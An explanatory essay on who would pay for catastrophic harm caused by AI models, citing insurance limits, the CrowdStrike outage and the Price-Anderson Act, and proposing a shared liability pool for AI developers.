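Anthropic could pay a $100 million judgment out of less than a day's revenue. But it warns in its prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover the harm (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to describe their risks broadly to investors, so the warning is not a forecast, but there are good reasons to take it seriously.

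Insurers can cover house fires because few of their customers have one on the same day, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed millions of computers. Engineers could start to fix the fault within hours, but Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, still lost about $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it.

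A contract between two AI companies doesn't increase the total amount they can pay for harm. If a model caused $1 trillion of harm, a $20 million indemnity would cover 0.002% of it, and even an unlimited indemnity would cover only what the company that gave it could pay. Injured people and taxpayers would bear most of the rest.

The United States addressed a similar problem with nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and, since 1975, to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The two layers now provide more than $16 billion. The act also limits the industry's total liability, leaving Congress to decide what to do about any larger loss. AI developers could contribute to a similar pool, and a funder could make membership a condition of its investment. The pool would pay victims more reliably than a chain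 of indemnities, but a limit on liability would weaken each developer's reason to prevent the largest disasters.
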